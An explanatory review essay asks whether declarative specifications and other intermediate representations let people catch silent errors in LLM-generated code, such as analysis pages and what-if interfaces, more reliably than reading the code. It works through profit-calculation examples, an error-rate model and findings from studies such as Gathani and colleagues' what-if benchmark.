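# Do intermediate representations make language-model outputs easier to check than generated code?

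## What is an intermediate representation, and what does it mean to check one?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a written request. People use such models to query databases, analyse spreadsheets and build whole applications, and many of these users cannot read the code they get back. An intermediate representation, or layer for short, is a structured description of what a program should do, or of what it does, that sits between the request and the running code. The hope is that a person who cannot judge the code, or has no time to, can judge the layer instead.

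The term predates language models. Compilers, which translate one notation into another the same way every time, have long used internal representations that no user sees. Early question-answering systems for databases used them too. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) reported that most systems of the day turned an English question into a logical query, then translated that query into the database's own language. The advantages it listed were for developers, who could attach the same front end to a different database or move it to a new subject area. A later review, *NLI4DB* (2025), gives much the same reasons and adds that the layer should be unambiguous. Reading the layer to catch the system's mistakes is a different use, and a representation that suits a machine may be hard for a person to read.

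### From request to result

Suppose an analyst at a bank asks which changes would bring churn (the share of customers who leave) below 20 per cent among customers in Germany, without changing salaries. Under direct generation, the language model writes code directly from this question. The code loads the data, fits a predictive model, searches for a solution and draws the screen. The analyst sees the screen and can, in principle, open the code.

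Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, built a two-stage route for questions of this kind. The language model first writes a specification, meaning an intermediate representation that exists before the code and that the code must satisfy. In simplified notation, the bank's question would become something like this:

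```
scope:       customers in Germany
outcome:     churn
objective:   below 20%
change:      tenure, number of products
constraint:  salary fixed
analysis:    constrained goal seek
```

A compiler then turns the specification into an interactive page with controls and charts, and the same specification always yields the same page.

The fields hold the analytical intent, meaning what the person wants analysed. The scope is the subset of data, the objective is the quantity to raise, lower or reach, and the constraints are the limits a solution must stay within. The implementation is the code and technical choices that carry out the intent. A silent error is a mistake that makes the program carry out a different analysis from the one requested, while it still runs and its results look plausible. If the code drops the restriction to Germany, the page still loads and the sliders still move, but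 the churn figure includes customers from other countries.

A specification like this one is declarative: it gives the result that the person wants, without the steps that compute it. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works in the same way. A request for the phone numbers of everyone in the sales department takes two lines:

```sql
SELECT employee, phone FROM employees
WHERE department = 'sales'
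```

Ordinary step-by-step code for the same job, in the programming language Python, could be this:

```python
for row in employees:
    if row["department"] == "sales": print(row["employee"], row["phone"])
```

The SQL version specifies the condition that a row must meet and leaves the search to the database. The Python version specifies each step of the search, which is to take each row in turn, test it, and print it if it passes. At two lines, the versions are about equally easy to read.

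### Forms of the layer

Named fields are the form of intermediate representation most like a paper questionnaire. Even they don't fully separate intent from implementation, because the specification language of Gathani and colleagues includes a field for the type of predictive model. An analyst who knows exactly which customers to study may have no view on whether a random forest is the right choice.

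SQL can be either an intermediate representation or the code to be checked, depending on the reader. Gathani and colleagues class it as an interpretable intermediate representation, and it can serve as one for a programmer. For someone who has never learnt SQL, it is the code, and it needs an intermediate representation of its own.

Formal logic moves further from the machinery. In Masque, one of the systems that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe, a question about the capitals of the countries bordering Greece became this:

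```
answer([Capital, Country]) :-
    is_country(Country), borders(Country, greece), capital_of(Capital, Country).
```

The query asks for every pair of a capital and a country that meets the three conditions, and it mentions no table or column. Logic can also make an ambiguous English request precise. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another expects 1, 3, 4, with both copies of the repeated number removed. A one-line condition that every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list rules out the first reading. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) applies the idea to Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user checks a short formal query by hand, and a program called Astrogator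 then attempts formal verification, a machine proof that the generated code satisfies the query.

Plain language is the easiest form to read, but a machine cannot run a sentence such as "the list should be sorted before merging" as a test. Worse, as *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) points out, a model may write that a merged list "is updated properly", which sounds right but does not specify what the program must do.

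Programmers write many plain-language specifications for coding agents, which are models that plan, write and test software with little supervision. This practice is called spec-driven development. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that practitioners broadly agree that these documents should capture what to build. But they estimate that 77.6 per cent of the specification files in 266 active public projects also contained details of how to build it, often as specific as file paths and library versions. So a document called a "specification" may be much less declarative than its name suggests.

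Diagrams are the remaining form. In the graphical queries that Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe, each table appears as a frame with slots, and the user links slots across frames with the mouse. A diagram of operations has a box for each step of a computation and arrows for the data that passes between them. It is less declarative than a query because it lays out the steps, but the reader doesn't have to read query syntax.

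### Before the code or after it

Some intermediate representations, such as specifications, come before the code and are used to produce it. Software creates others afterwards by reading the finished code and describing it. The order affects where mistakes enter.

A specification can misstate the request, in which case a compiler reproduces the mistake exactly. It can also be too weak. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. In spec-driven development, a language model writes the code instead of a compiler, and the code may depart from the specification. Tests can reveal such a departure for the inputs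 tested, and a proof can rule it out for all inputs. Neither can establish that the specification was the right one. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle" for that other than the user.

A layer derived after the code has to be faithful, which means that it states what the code does without losing or altering anything relevant. If the description omits a step, the reader approves a different program from the one that runs. A faithful description of wrong code is still a success for the layer, because it shows the mistake, which the reader then has to notice. Tqa, a database interface from the mid-1980s, applied this principle by translating the SQL back into English so that users could see whether the system had misinterpreted their requests.

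*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar, more recent system for spreadsheets. The system uses fixed rules to translate the model's Python into numbered steps in near-ordinary English, which the user can edit and send back as a new request. The same text then both describes the old code and tells the model what new code to write, so both kinds of failure are possible.

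Whether an intermediate representation comes before or after the code, it concerns the program the model wrote, not the computation inside the model. Liu and colleagues expressly leave aside why the model produced one piece of code and not another. A representation could therefore be perfectly faithful to the program even if nobody understood the model.

### Four tasks

Liu and colleagues illustrate their system with a journalist who has a spreadsheet of astronauts and asks for each one's average mission length. The generated code divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the missions column. The journalist sees the results and the plain-language steps, but not the code.

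Understanding the output means being able to say that it divides hours by a count of "STS", and detecting the error means realising that this count is not the number of missions. In the scenario, astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle have a count of zero, so their cells come out empty, and the journalist sees the gaps and looks at the steps. Other errors are harder to notice. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz craft, so the correct average is 1,653.5 hours. The faulty rule counts only the Shuttle mission and yields 3,307, which looks like any other value in the table.

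To correct the mistake, the journalist has to supply a better rule (count the commas between missions and add one) and get the system to follow it. Changing the output for a new purpose is a different task. The journalist might later want the average for active astronauts only, which means altering one part of a correct calculation and leaving the rest alone. Lahiri treats changes to existing code as a separate problem, since the person's intent then consists of both the requested difference and all the behaviour that should stay the same.

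A person can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Somebody may paraphrase the "STS" step correctly without knowing that some missions lack those letters, and a colleague who cannot follow the formula may still see that the figure for Acaba is too high. Checking here means a person judging whether an output does what was wanted. This is mostly detection, but it also includes accepting correct outputs, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

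### Why ratings are not enough

The easiest way to evaluate a display is to ask people whether they like it, trust it or feel confident with it, but research on explanations of AI decisions gives good reason not to treat their answers as evidence of checking. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong in a quarter of cases. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals, even though they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more.

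People's confidence can also change separately from their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual reasoning puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when participants saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they also saw an explanation. Confidence changed only when the explanation appeared, rising from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

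Ratings do not always mislead. When Cohen and colleagues tested 80 other participants on verbal logic problems, the explanations that people rated highest also produced the highest accuracy. But nobody can tell from ratings alone whether they match accuracy. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), reviewing earlier research, likewise describes how perception can diverge from objective performance, including by making people more willing to accept erroneous outputs. None of this work concerns layers over generated code, so it cannot show how far liking misleads people there, but it does show that researchers have to measure error detection directly.

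Cohen and colleagues offer two usable measures: how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right, and how often they reject it and find the correct one when it is wrong. Together, these help identify people who don't check the answers, which a single accuracy score can hide. In their logic study, the AI was right on six questions in ten, so a participant who accepted every answer unread would have scored 60 per cent. However, the second measure combines detection with correction, so a person who rightly distrusts the AI but then picks another wrong answer counts as a failure.

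### The question

A claim that an intermediate representation is "easier to check" needs to specify who is checking, what the representation is compared with, and how ease is measured. The reader may be a programmer, an analyst who knows the data but does not code, or a manager who knows only the business. The representation may be compared with the generated code, with the result alone, or with another representation, and an improvement over the result alone does not establish an improvement over the code. The question here is whether a given group of readers catches more of the wrong outputs, without rejecting more of the right ones, when they have the representation than when they have the code. The time they take also matters, as does the separate question of whether they can then correct or change what they have checked.

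Much of the available evidence involves no human readers. Buçinca and colleagues cite a classification that separates tests with domain experts on real tasks, tests with lay people on simplified tasks, and tests with no people. Measuring how often a model writes a correct specification is a test of the last kind. Gathani and colleagues state that their evaluation is also of this kind, and that it does not show whether end users can read, validate and repair the specifications in practice.

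## Why might a declarative layer make checking easier?

The case for placing a declarative layer between a request and its code rests on five premises:

1. A few decisions settle whether an analysis is right.
2. A layer with named fields forces the model to state those decisions.
3. The code does what the layer says.
4. People can read the layer and compare it with what they want.
5. A person can correct a mistake in one field without disturbing the rest.

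It matters more that the code follows the layer than that each field can be corrected independently. If correcting one field affects another, the layer still helps people reject wrong outputs. But if the code does not follow the layer, someone can carefully read a correct specification, approve it, and still get a wrong answer.

### One question and three answers

Suppose a company with two regions asks: "What would US profit be if US marketing spend rose 15% and nothing else changed?" Its accounts (invented, in millions of dollars) look like this:

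| Region | Revenue | Marketing | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 500 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Europe | 400 | 80 | 250 | 70 |

US marketing rises from 100 to 115, so US profit falls from 100 to 85. A correct program needs three lines, and a correct specification needs four:

```python
us = data[data.region == "US"]
marketing = us.marketing.sum() * 1.15
profit = us.revenue.sum() - marketing - us.other_costs.sum()    # 85
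```

```
scope:       US
outcome:     profit
change:      marketing, increase by 15%
constraint:  everything else fixed
```

A model that drops the restriction to the US adds up both regions and gets 143:

```python
marketing = data.marketing.sum() * 1.15
profit = data.revenue.sum() - marketing - data.other_costs.sum()    # 143
```

```
scope:       all regions
outcome:     profit
change:      marketing, increase by 15%
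constraint:  everything else fixed
```

A model that reads "by 15%" as "to 15" cuts the marketing budget instead of raising it, and gets 185:

```python
us = data[data.region == "US"]
marketing = 15
profit = us.revenue.sum() - marketing - us.other_costs.sum()    # 185
```

```
scope:       US
outcome:     profit
change:      marketing, set to 15
constraint:  everything else fixed
```

All three programs run and print one number. An analyst who remembers that US profit is now 100 should distrust 185, because extra spending with nothing else changed can only lower profit. The figure of 143 is more dangerous because the whole company now makes 170, and an analyst comparing it with that total would see a believable fall.

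In an example this short, the code is almost as easy to read as the specification. The argument for a declarative layer applies to longer programs, such as the interactive pages that Gathani and colleagues studied, where the same three lines would be surrounded by much more code. The specification for this question would still be four lines long.

### Who makes the argument

Gathani and colleagues trace silent errors in data analysis to the model producing the meaning of the analysis and its implementation at the same time, in the same artefact, so the choice of subset, goal and limits is "never stated anywhere the user can see". They propose a checkpoint where someone can compare the named fields with the question before any interface exists.

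The fields come from *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025), which derived a grammar of what-if analysis from patterns that recurred across 141 publications. The paper proposed using the resulting specification language to inspect and validate a model's interpretation. Because the fields are based on what past analyses needed, it is plausible that a short list is enough for what-if questions, though not for data analysis in general.

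Lahiri makes the argument for software in general, and calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Programmers have always faced this gap, but language models widen it because they write code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right, runs, and often passes a few tests even when it is wrong. Lahiri proposes translating the request into statements that a machine can check, with the level of detail depending on what is at stake. The lightest are tests, which each pair one input with its expected output. Next come conditions that the program checks as it runs, then logical conditions that a verifier proves for every possible input. The most complete are descriptions written in small special-purpose languages, from which software generates the code.

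A test needs to cover only the point in doubt. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, searches for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to pick the right output. For the profit question, it could show the accounts above and let the user confirm or reject 85 as the answer. In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-generated code with TiCoder, up from 40 per cent without it.

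That is a large effect on real people, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. Its participants also judged concrete examples rather than declarative fields. To confirm that 85 is right, a person has to work out the answer for that case, but they can confirm `scope: US` without doing any arithmetic.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, goes further in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* (2026). SQL programmers store the query but not the database's plan for running it. Chlipala wants most programming to work this way, with programmers keeping the specifications and throwing away and regenerating the code.

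Chlipala expects specifications to be easier to audit because they leave out the clever data structures and algorithms that make programs fast. The effort saved therefore depends on the program, and Chlipala predicts the widest gap between specification and code where performance gets the most attention. The profit calculation has no such optimizations to leave out, so its specification only spares a reader the rest of the page's code.

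The two proposals also differ on who does the checking. Gathani and colleagues want a person to inspect each specification. Chlipala sees human attention as the bottleneck and wants machine-checked proofs to replace human review of generated code, leaving people to review the specification. Both plans fail if people miss an error in the specification.

In Brooker's (2025) view, people mostly work with a model in a loop and return to exact notation when a mistake would matter and "it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong". The notations Brooker names are SQL, TLA+ (a language for specifying how systems behave) and Rust. Rust is an ordinary programming language, so the benefit Brooker has in mind is precision, whether or not the notation is declarative.

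### Do a few decisions settle the answer?

Four decisions nearly determine the answer to the profit question: which region, which outcome, how large a change, and what stays fixed. The premise would be false if the result also depended on many small choices that no field records. Gathani and colleagues found one such choice in a generated page that searched for a way to reach a sales target. The page tried too coarse a grid of values and reported that the target was out of reach. Their specification language has no field for grid spacing either, and their own route avoids the problem only because the compiler fixes the search method in advance.

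For open research questions, fixing the data and the quantity to estimate can still leave the answer unsettled. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then let them make every other choice. The agents produced 4,946 analyses across three datasets, of which 3,303 passed an automated audit for sound methods. Even the analyses that passed disagreed about whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology or further from it. The agents differed in which other variables they adjusted for, how they pooled survey years, and how they calculated uncertainty.

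A fuller specification did much better. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one human team's written description of its analysis of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The agents were free to depart from the description where they saw reason to. Their estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the choices the description left open did not change the conclusion. This is one description of one analysis, but it suggests that a finite list of decisions can be enough to determine the conclusion if it includes the right decisions.

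*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) offers evidence on how long that list must be. It pooled 204 of the AI analyses of the red-card question with 19 by human teams, and used language models to extract the decisions from the code. The analyses took different paths at 317 points, but only 17 of these were both truly contested and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them.

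A statistical model based only on those 17 choices accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis, when tested on analyses that were not used to fit it. Expanding the list to 36 choices raised the figure to 29 per cent. So the 17 choices accounted for most of the variation the researchers could predict, but most of the total variation remained unexplained. The 17 choices accounted for just 3 per cent of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. The most influential choice was how to calculate the standard errors, which measure uncertainty, and a what-if specification has no field for that.

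*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also found a weak link between named decisions and estimates in another study, which gave many analysts the same social-science question. Fifteen named decisions explained 4 per cent of the variance in human researchers' estimates and 0.2 per cent of the variance in estimates from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

These results are evidence against the premise for open-ended research. They are weaker evidence against it for questions like the company's, because they measure why defensible analyses disagree, and an analysis that reports 143 for US profit is wrong. The premise is strongest where a question has one right answer and the ways of getting it wrong are familiar.

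### Do named fields force the model to state its decisions?

Gathani and colleagues claim that named fields make omissions easier to notice. When a model writes the page directly, nothing requires it to specify a scope, an objective or a constraint. Code that lacks a filter for the US still looks complete, but a form would show a blank space beside "scope".

The advantage disappears if the form allows blanks, and their specification language does. Scope is optional, and the compiler fills in missing defaults. The mistake that produces 143 could therefore look like this:

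```
outcome:     profit
change:      marketing, increase by 15%
constraint:  everything else fixed
```

Every line in this specification matches the question, so to find the mistake the reader has to notice a missing line, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. A stricter format would reject the specification without a scope line and make the model write `scope: all regions`, where the reader could see the mistake.

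Analysts can leave decisions out of a free-form report because nothing forces them to state each one. The AI analysts in the red-card study wrote reports to accompany their code, but Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64 per cent of the code's decisions from the reports alone. When they matched code and report directly, some 7 to 9 per cent of decisions had no counterpart in the text. This second estimate is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when they used a different language model for the matching.

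Fixed fields, however, record only the decisions that their designer expected, even when a model fills in every field. Bertran and colleagues had listed decisions for the same analyses, but their list omitted 60 per cent of the most common decision points that Balaji and colleagues found, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached.

A model can also fill in a field without deciding anything. In an earlier essay, *rewrite all the code all the time*, Chlipala makes this point about EARS, a template for software requirements that puts fixed keywords such as WHILE, WHEN and SHALL around ordinary English phrases. The keywords have exact meanings, but a phrase such as "payment equal to the cost" is open to interpretation. An entry such as `change: marketing up 15` has the same weakness, since it fits both 85 and other answers. The field must require an operation (increase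 by, or set to), a number and a unit.

A strict form may make a wrong entry easier to see than a wrong line of code, but it does not make the entries correct. Gathani and colleagues write that an explicit representation "does not make LLMs better analysts", and in their tests models often filled in the fields wrongly.

### Does the code follow the layer?

Suppose every field in the specification for the profit question is correct, but the program behind it sums the whole table instead of just the US rows. The answer is again 143. This time, reading the specification carefully makes things worse, because the analyst sees that the scope is correct and so has a reason to trust the wrong number.

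When a language model writes code from a specification, each new program may depart from that specification. A fixed compiler reduces this risk. The one that Gathani and colleagues built always filters the data by scope before it trains the predictive model. They designed it this way after they found a generated page that had applied the scope only to the starting figures and trained the predictive model on a wider set of data. A compiler can still contain a bug, which will produce the same mistake for every user, but its developers need to find and fix it only once.

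Chlipala would use a machine-checked proof to show that the program meets its specification. For the profit program, the proof would rule out mistakenly summing the whole table, but it would not catch a specification with the wrong scope.

### Can people read the layer and compare it with what they want?

To make the comparison, the reader must understand the notation, know what they want, and actually look. All three seem easy in the profit example. Anyone who knows that the US marketing budget is 100 will question `set to 15`.

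Larger programs may not allow such short specifications. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the programming blog Haskell for all, rejects the idea that specification documents are simpler than the code they describe. A specification that has to settle everything the code settles may grow as long and intricate as the code, which would make it no easier to check.

Chlipala agrees that specifications and programs lie on a spectrum and can even share a language, but argues that a specification can leave out how the program achieves its speed. Which view is right therefore depends on what a given program consists of. A page of charts contains a lot of code that no analyst needs to approve, while a payroll system consists largely of rules, each of which somebody has to approve.

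Experts can misread even short specifications. Lahiri used software to test the quality of formal specifications, and it found three that human reviewers had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies that the reviewers had missed. The specifications were logical conditions about programs, which are harder to read than a field marked "scope", but the reviewers also had far more training than the average business analyst.

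A person may also not have decided exactly what they want before reading the layer. The company's manager may ask about US profit, read `scope: US`, and only then realise that the board will want the figure for the whole company. The layer prompted a better question, but the manager had no definite intention to check the original answer against.

### Can someone correct one field and leave the rest alone?

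The analyst gets from 185 to 85 by replacing `set to 15` with `increase by 15%`. The scope, outcome and constraint stay the same, and the compiler produces a new page. A programmer could make an equally small change to the Python, so the declarative layer helps people who cannot edit the code. They would otherwise have to ask the model for a new program, which might differ from the old one in other places too.

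The premise fails when fields depend on each other. In the specification language of Gathani and colleagues, the type of predictive model has to suit the outcome. A two-valued outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, needs a different type of model than a quantity such as sales. An analyst who changes the outcome from one to the other must therefore also change the model field, or rely on the compiler to report the mismatch.

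It can also fail because of who makes the correction. When Gathani and colleagues asked language models to repair a named error, the models sometimes altered neighbouring fields. In one case, a model confused a filter, which selects the rows to change, with the scope, which selects the rows to analyse. The same confusion in the profit example could turn a request to fix `set to 15` into this:

```
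scope:       all regions
outcome:     profit
change:      marketing in the US, increase by 15%
constraint:  everything else fixed
```

The size of the change is now right, but the answer, 155, is the whole company's profit after US marketing rises to 115. An analyst who looks only at the corrected field will approve it. Gathani and colleagues suggest letting the model rewrite only the field being corrected, which would prevent this error. Comparing the old and new specifications line by line would also reveal it.

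### What the specification still hides

Chlipala proposes a demanding test for a specification, which is whether a company could safely use any program that satisfies it, even one written by its fiercest competitor. The correct specification for the profit question fails this test in several ways.

The specification names profit as the outcome but doesn't define it. If the company pays tax at 20 per cent and its managers mean profit after tax, the answer is 68 instead of 85. The specification also gives no period, so a competitor could pick last year's accounts.

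A deeper problem is that `everything else fixed` is ambiguous. Read strictly, it holds revenue at 500, so profit is 85. But companies advertise to sell more, and a manager may take the phrase to mean that the company makes no other decisions while customers respond as they normally would. If each extra dollar of marketing brings in two dollars of revenue, the additional 15 brings in 30, and profit becomes 530 − 115 − 300 = 115. Profit then rises instead of falling, so the manager would draw the opposite conclusion about the budget. The two readings give the same profit only if the extra marketing brings in no revenue. If other costs stay the same, profit rises whenever an extra dollar of marketing brings in more than a dollar of revenue.

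Gathani and colleagues' system uses a predictive model, learned from past data, to link the inputs to the outcome. The specification gives the model's type but not the relationship it has learned, so an analyst could approve every field and still not know whether the page assumes that sales respond to marketing. Chlipala expects the remaining risk to lie in the specification, perhaps most of all in how it describes the systems around the program. In this example, the surrounding system is the company's customers.

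More fields would help:

```
scope:           US, current year
outcome:         profit = revenue - marketing - other costs, before tax
change:          marketing, increase by 15%
constraint:      other costs fixed
sales response:  none
```

Far fewer wrong answers can satisfy every line of this version. It also takes longer to read, and `sales response: none` may confuse someone who has never thought about sales response. Each gap a designer closes makes the specification more like the detailed document that Haskell for all describes.

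### How many errors get through?

A simple model shows how the premises combine. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong when the model writes code directly, and *d* the chance that a person notices a wrong one. The share of outputs that are wrong and unnoticed is then

*e*(1 − *d*).

With a layer, let *e′* be the share of specifications that are wrong or leave out something that matters, and *d′* the chance that a person notices. Let *c* be the chance that the code departs from a correct layer. The unnoticed share is roughly

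*e′*(1 − *d′*) + *c*.

The sum slightly overstates the risk, because *c* applies only when the layer is right, and because people may sometimes notice from the result that the code departs from the layer. If models make as many mistakes with the layer as without it (*e* = *e′*), the layer reduces unnoticed errors when *e*(*d′* − *d*) is greater than *c*, meaning that the extra mistakes people catch outnumber the new ones introduced between the layer and the code.

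The two cases below and their numbers are invented. In the first, an analyst cannot read code, and a compiler translates the analyst's specifications. In the second, an experienced programmer works on a team where a language model writes the code from the specification.

| Invented values | Analyst with a compiler | Programmer with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with code alone, *e* | 30% | 10% |
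| Chance of noticing, *d* | 20% | 70% |
| **Unnoticed errors with code alone** | **24%** | **3%** |
| Wrong or incomplete layers, *e′* | 30% | 12% |
| Chance of noticing, *d′* | 70% | 80% |
| Code departs from a correct layer, *c* | 2% | 5% |
| **Unnoticed errors with the layer** | **11%** | **7.4%** |

For the analyst, the layer cuts unnoticed errors by more than half, even though the model makes just as many mistakes as before. For the programmer, unnoticed errors more than double, although the programmer spots a larger share of the mistakes in the layer than in the code. Even if the programmer caught every mistake in the layer, 5 per cent of programs would still depart from a correct layer, which is more than the 3 per cent of errors that went unnoticed before. Both cases would look like successes in an experiment that measured only how well people spot mistakes in the layer.

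TiCoder's rise from 40 to 84 per cent does not give a value for *d* or *d′*, because it combines the ability to reject wrong code with the ability to accept right code. The model omits checking time and the consequences of rejecting correct outputs, and it weights all errors equally.

Hidden decisions also limit how many errors the analyst can catch. Suppose that, of the 30 wrong outputs in every 100, six come from decisions that are not in the specification, such as whether profit means profit before tax. Someone who reads only the fields cannot catch those six, so *d′* cannot exceed 80 per cent. Because 2 per cent of programs also depart from the layer, the analyst would miss about eight wrong answers in every 100, however carefully they read.

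## Does a specification expose errors that generated code hides?

Measured error rates for what-if questions come mainly from one paper by Gathani and colleagues. They had language models write some interactive pages directly and, for others, write specifications that a compiler turned into pages. In the paper's first version, from April 2026, the evidence against direct generation came from three authors trying six questions in two chatbots. A September revision replaced this test with a larger experiment. In both versions, researchers with an answer key, rather than analysts who needed an answer, judged the models' work.

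### Questions with an agreed reading

The benchmark has 405 questions about five public business datasets, which cover customers leaving a bank, recipients opening marketing emails, advertising and weekly sales, responses to marketing campaigns, and Spotify's finances. Sensitivity questions ask how an outcome would change if an input took a new value or moved across a range. Goal-seeking questions ask which inputs would produce a desired outcome, and importance questions ask which inputs matter most. Including variants, such as those that add constraints or use only part of the data, there are 11 question types.

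The researchers wrote 181 of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other 224. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage in interpreting the questions it wrote.

Two coders separately broke down the meaning of each question into six components: the scope, the outcome variable, the perturbation (the change to an input), the constraints, the objective and the type of analysis. They disagreed on 179 questions, or 44.2 per cent. Most disputes were about whether a question concerned a subset or the full dataset, or whether a gradual change meant one new value or a range. The coders settled all but 19 by discussion, and a third coder decided the rest.

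The coders' agreed readings became the answer key. But if trained coders read nearly half the questions differently at first, some of the models' "errors" will be reasonable readings that the coders did not choose. The disagreement is also a good reason to show users the interpretation, because when a question has two sensible readings, only the person who asked it knows which one they meant.

### Pages written directly

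In the direct-generation experiment, Gathani and colleagues gave the same 150 questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received the question and the names and types of the data columns, and had one attempt to write a Python script that would train a predictive model and display a page with sliders, a chart and a live prediction. The researchers had first refined their instructions on other questions until routine coding errors stopped appearing, so that the test would measure understanding more than such errors.

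Depending on the model, 17.3 to 44.7 per cent of attempts still produced no working page. Among the pages that worked, 35.5 to 81.9 per cent had at least one of the six components wrong. Models did worst on objectives and constraints, misrepresenting them in up to 77.5 and 58.2 per cent, respectively, of the questions that had them.

The rates for objectives are less precise than they look. A language model scored the code by comparing it with the key. When one author rescored 40 pages by hand, the author agreed with the scoring model on 90 per cent of judgements overall but only 80 per cent of those about objectives. The number of questions with an objective should be the same for every model tested, because it depends only on the key, but the scoring model counted 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 102 for GPT-5 and 131 for GPT-4o. The component rates also include code that crashed, although the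 abstract presents them as rates for pages that rendered.

The paper's main worked example is the goal-seeking page whose search grid was too coarse. The best combination on the grid gave 933,027, less than 2 per cent short of the 950,000 sales target. Settings between the grid points reached the target, but the page reported it as unachievable, which could lead a manager to drop a workable plan.

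The compiler's fixed search method prevents this error even if nobody reads a specification, and none of the specification's fields would have exposed it.

Four further examples are meant to show silent errors of other kinds:

| Question, shortened | Answer key | Generated page |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two sources of views in weeks with "high promotional activity" | Weeks with high sales | Weeks with many advertising impressions |
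| Find the purchases needed for customers with PhDs to reach a response rate of 85% | Maximise the response rate | Find where the rate crosses 85% |
| Find the best spending mix, with limits on income and catalogue purchases | Maximise response to the campaign | Maximise total spending |
| Reduce customer losses without "drastically" raising age or cutting tenure | Age within 5 years, tenure within 3 | No limits on either |

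In every row, the key contains something missing from the question. The models' readings of "high promotional activity" and "reach 85%" are arguably closer to the wording than the key is. Setting no limits on age and tenure is a real omission, but no model could have inferred the figures 5 and 3 from the question. The mismatch rates therefore include unresolved ambiguities as well as mistakes.

The page about promotional activity also weakens the claim that generated pages hide their choices. It was prominently labelled as covering weeks with at least 1,340,852 promotional impressions. A user who had meant high-sales weeks could have read the label and objected, although Gathani and colleagues call the substitution undetectable from the interface. A clear label can show a page's scope without a separate specification, but direct generation doesn't guarantee that the page will have a label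 or that the label will match the code.

### Six fields and a compiler

The specifications use the Praxa Specification Language, which has six top-level fields. In the earlier *PRAXA* paper, Gathani and colleagues explain them with a question about whether a certain person would get a loan if their capital gain were 20,000 instead of 3,411. In simplified notation, the specification is:

```
dataset:         census records
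outputVariable:  Income (above or below $50,000)
objective:       reach a target: Income of $50,000 or more
model:           m1 = random forest classifier
scope:           s1 = person 446
experiments:     perturb Capital Gain to 20000, using m1 and s1
```

The `dataset` field names the source and any new columns to calculate from it. The `outputVariable` field gives the quantity under study, which here is whether the person's income exceeds $50,000. The user asked about a loan, but the data contain no loan decisions. The field shows this substitution, which a user might well question. The `objective` here is a target, and `model` holds the type of predictive model.

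`scope` can select columns as well as rows, for example to exclude economic indicators that a manager cannot influence. `experiments` lists the actions to carry out, and the system has a fixed response to each. If the user perturbs an input, the system reruns the prediction. If the user sets constraints, it searches for values that satisfy them. It retrains the model if the user reweights the inputs, and shows several scenarios side by side if the user requests a comparison.

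The compiler checks that the specification is well formed, runs the calculations for that type of question, and then draws the page by fixed rules. A numeric input gets a slider, a category gets a drop-down menu, and a scope becomes a filter that stays on the page.

The compiler can filter the data by scope before training only if the experiment refers to the scope's identifier, which is `s1` in the example. Without `s1` in the last line, the `scope` field would still look right, but the compiler would ignore it and use everyone's records. Models left out this reference in 29 specifications, and a reader who checked only the `scope` field would approve all of them.

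### About half the specifications were right

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a specification for each of the 405 questions, 1,215 in total. The model first chose which of the 11 types a question belonged to, then wrote the specification using the language's rules, a description of the data and two to four worked examples.

In the first step, Gathani and colleagues found 119 disagreements between the models and the human coders. The models were wrong in 102 of these and the coders in 17. The researchers used the better label in each case for the second step, so the results leave out some mistakes that a real user would encounter. They had also extended the language to fit the questions, for example by letting "higher estimated salary" mean the top quarter of salaries. New questions might need further extensions.

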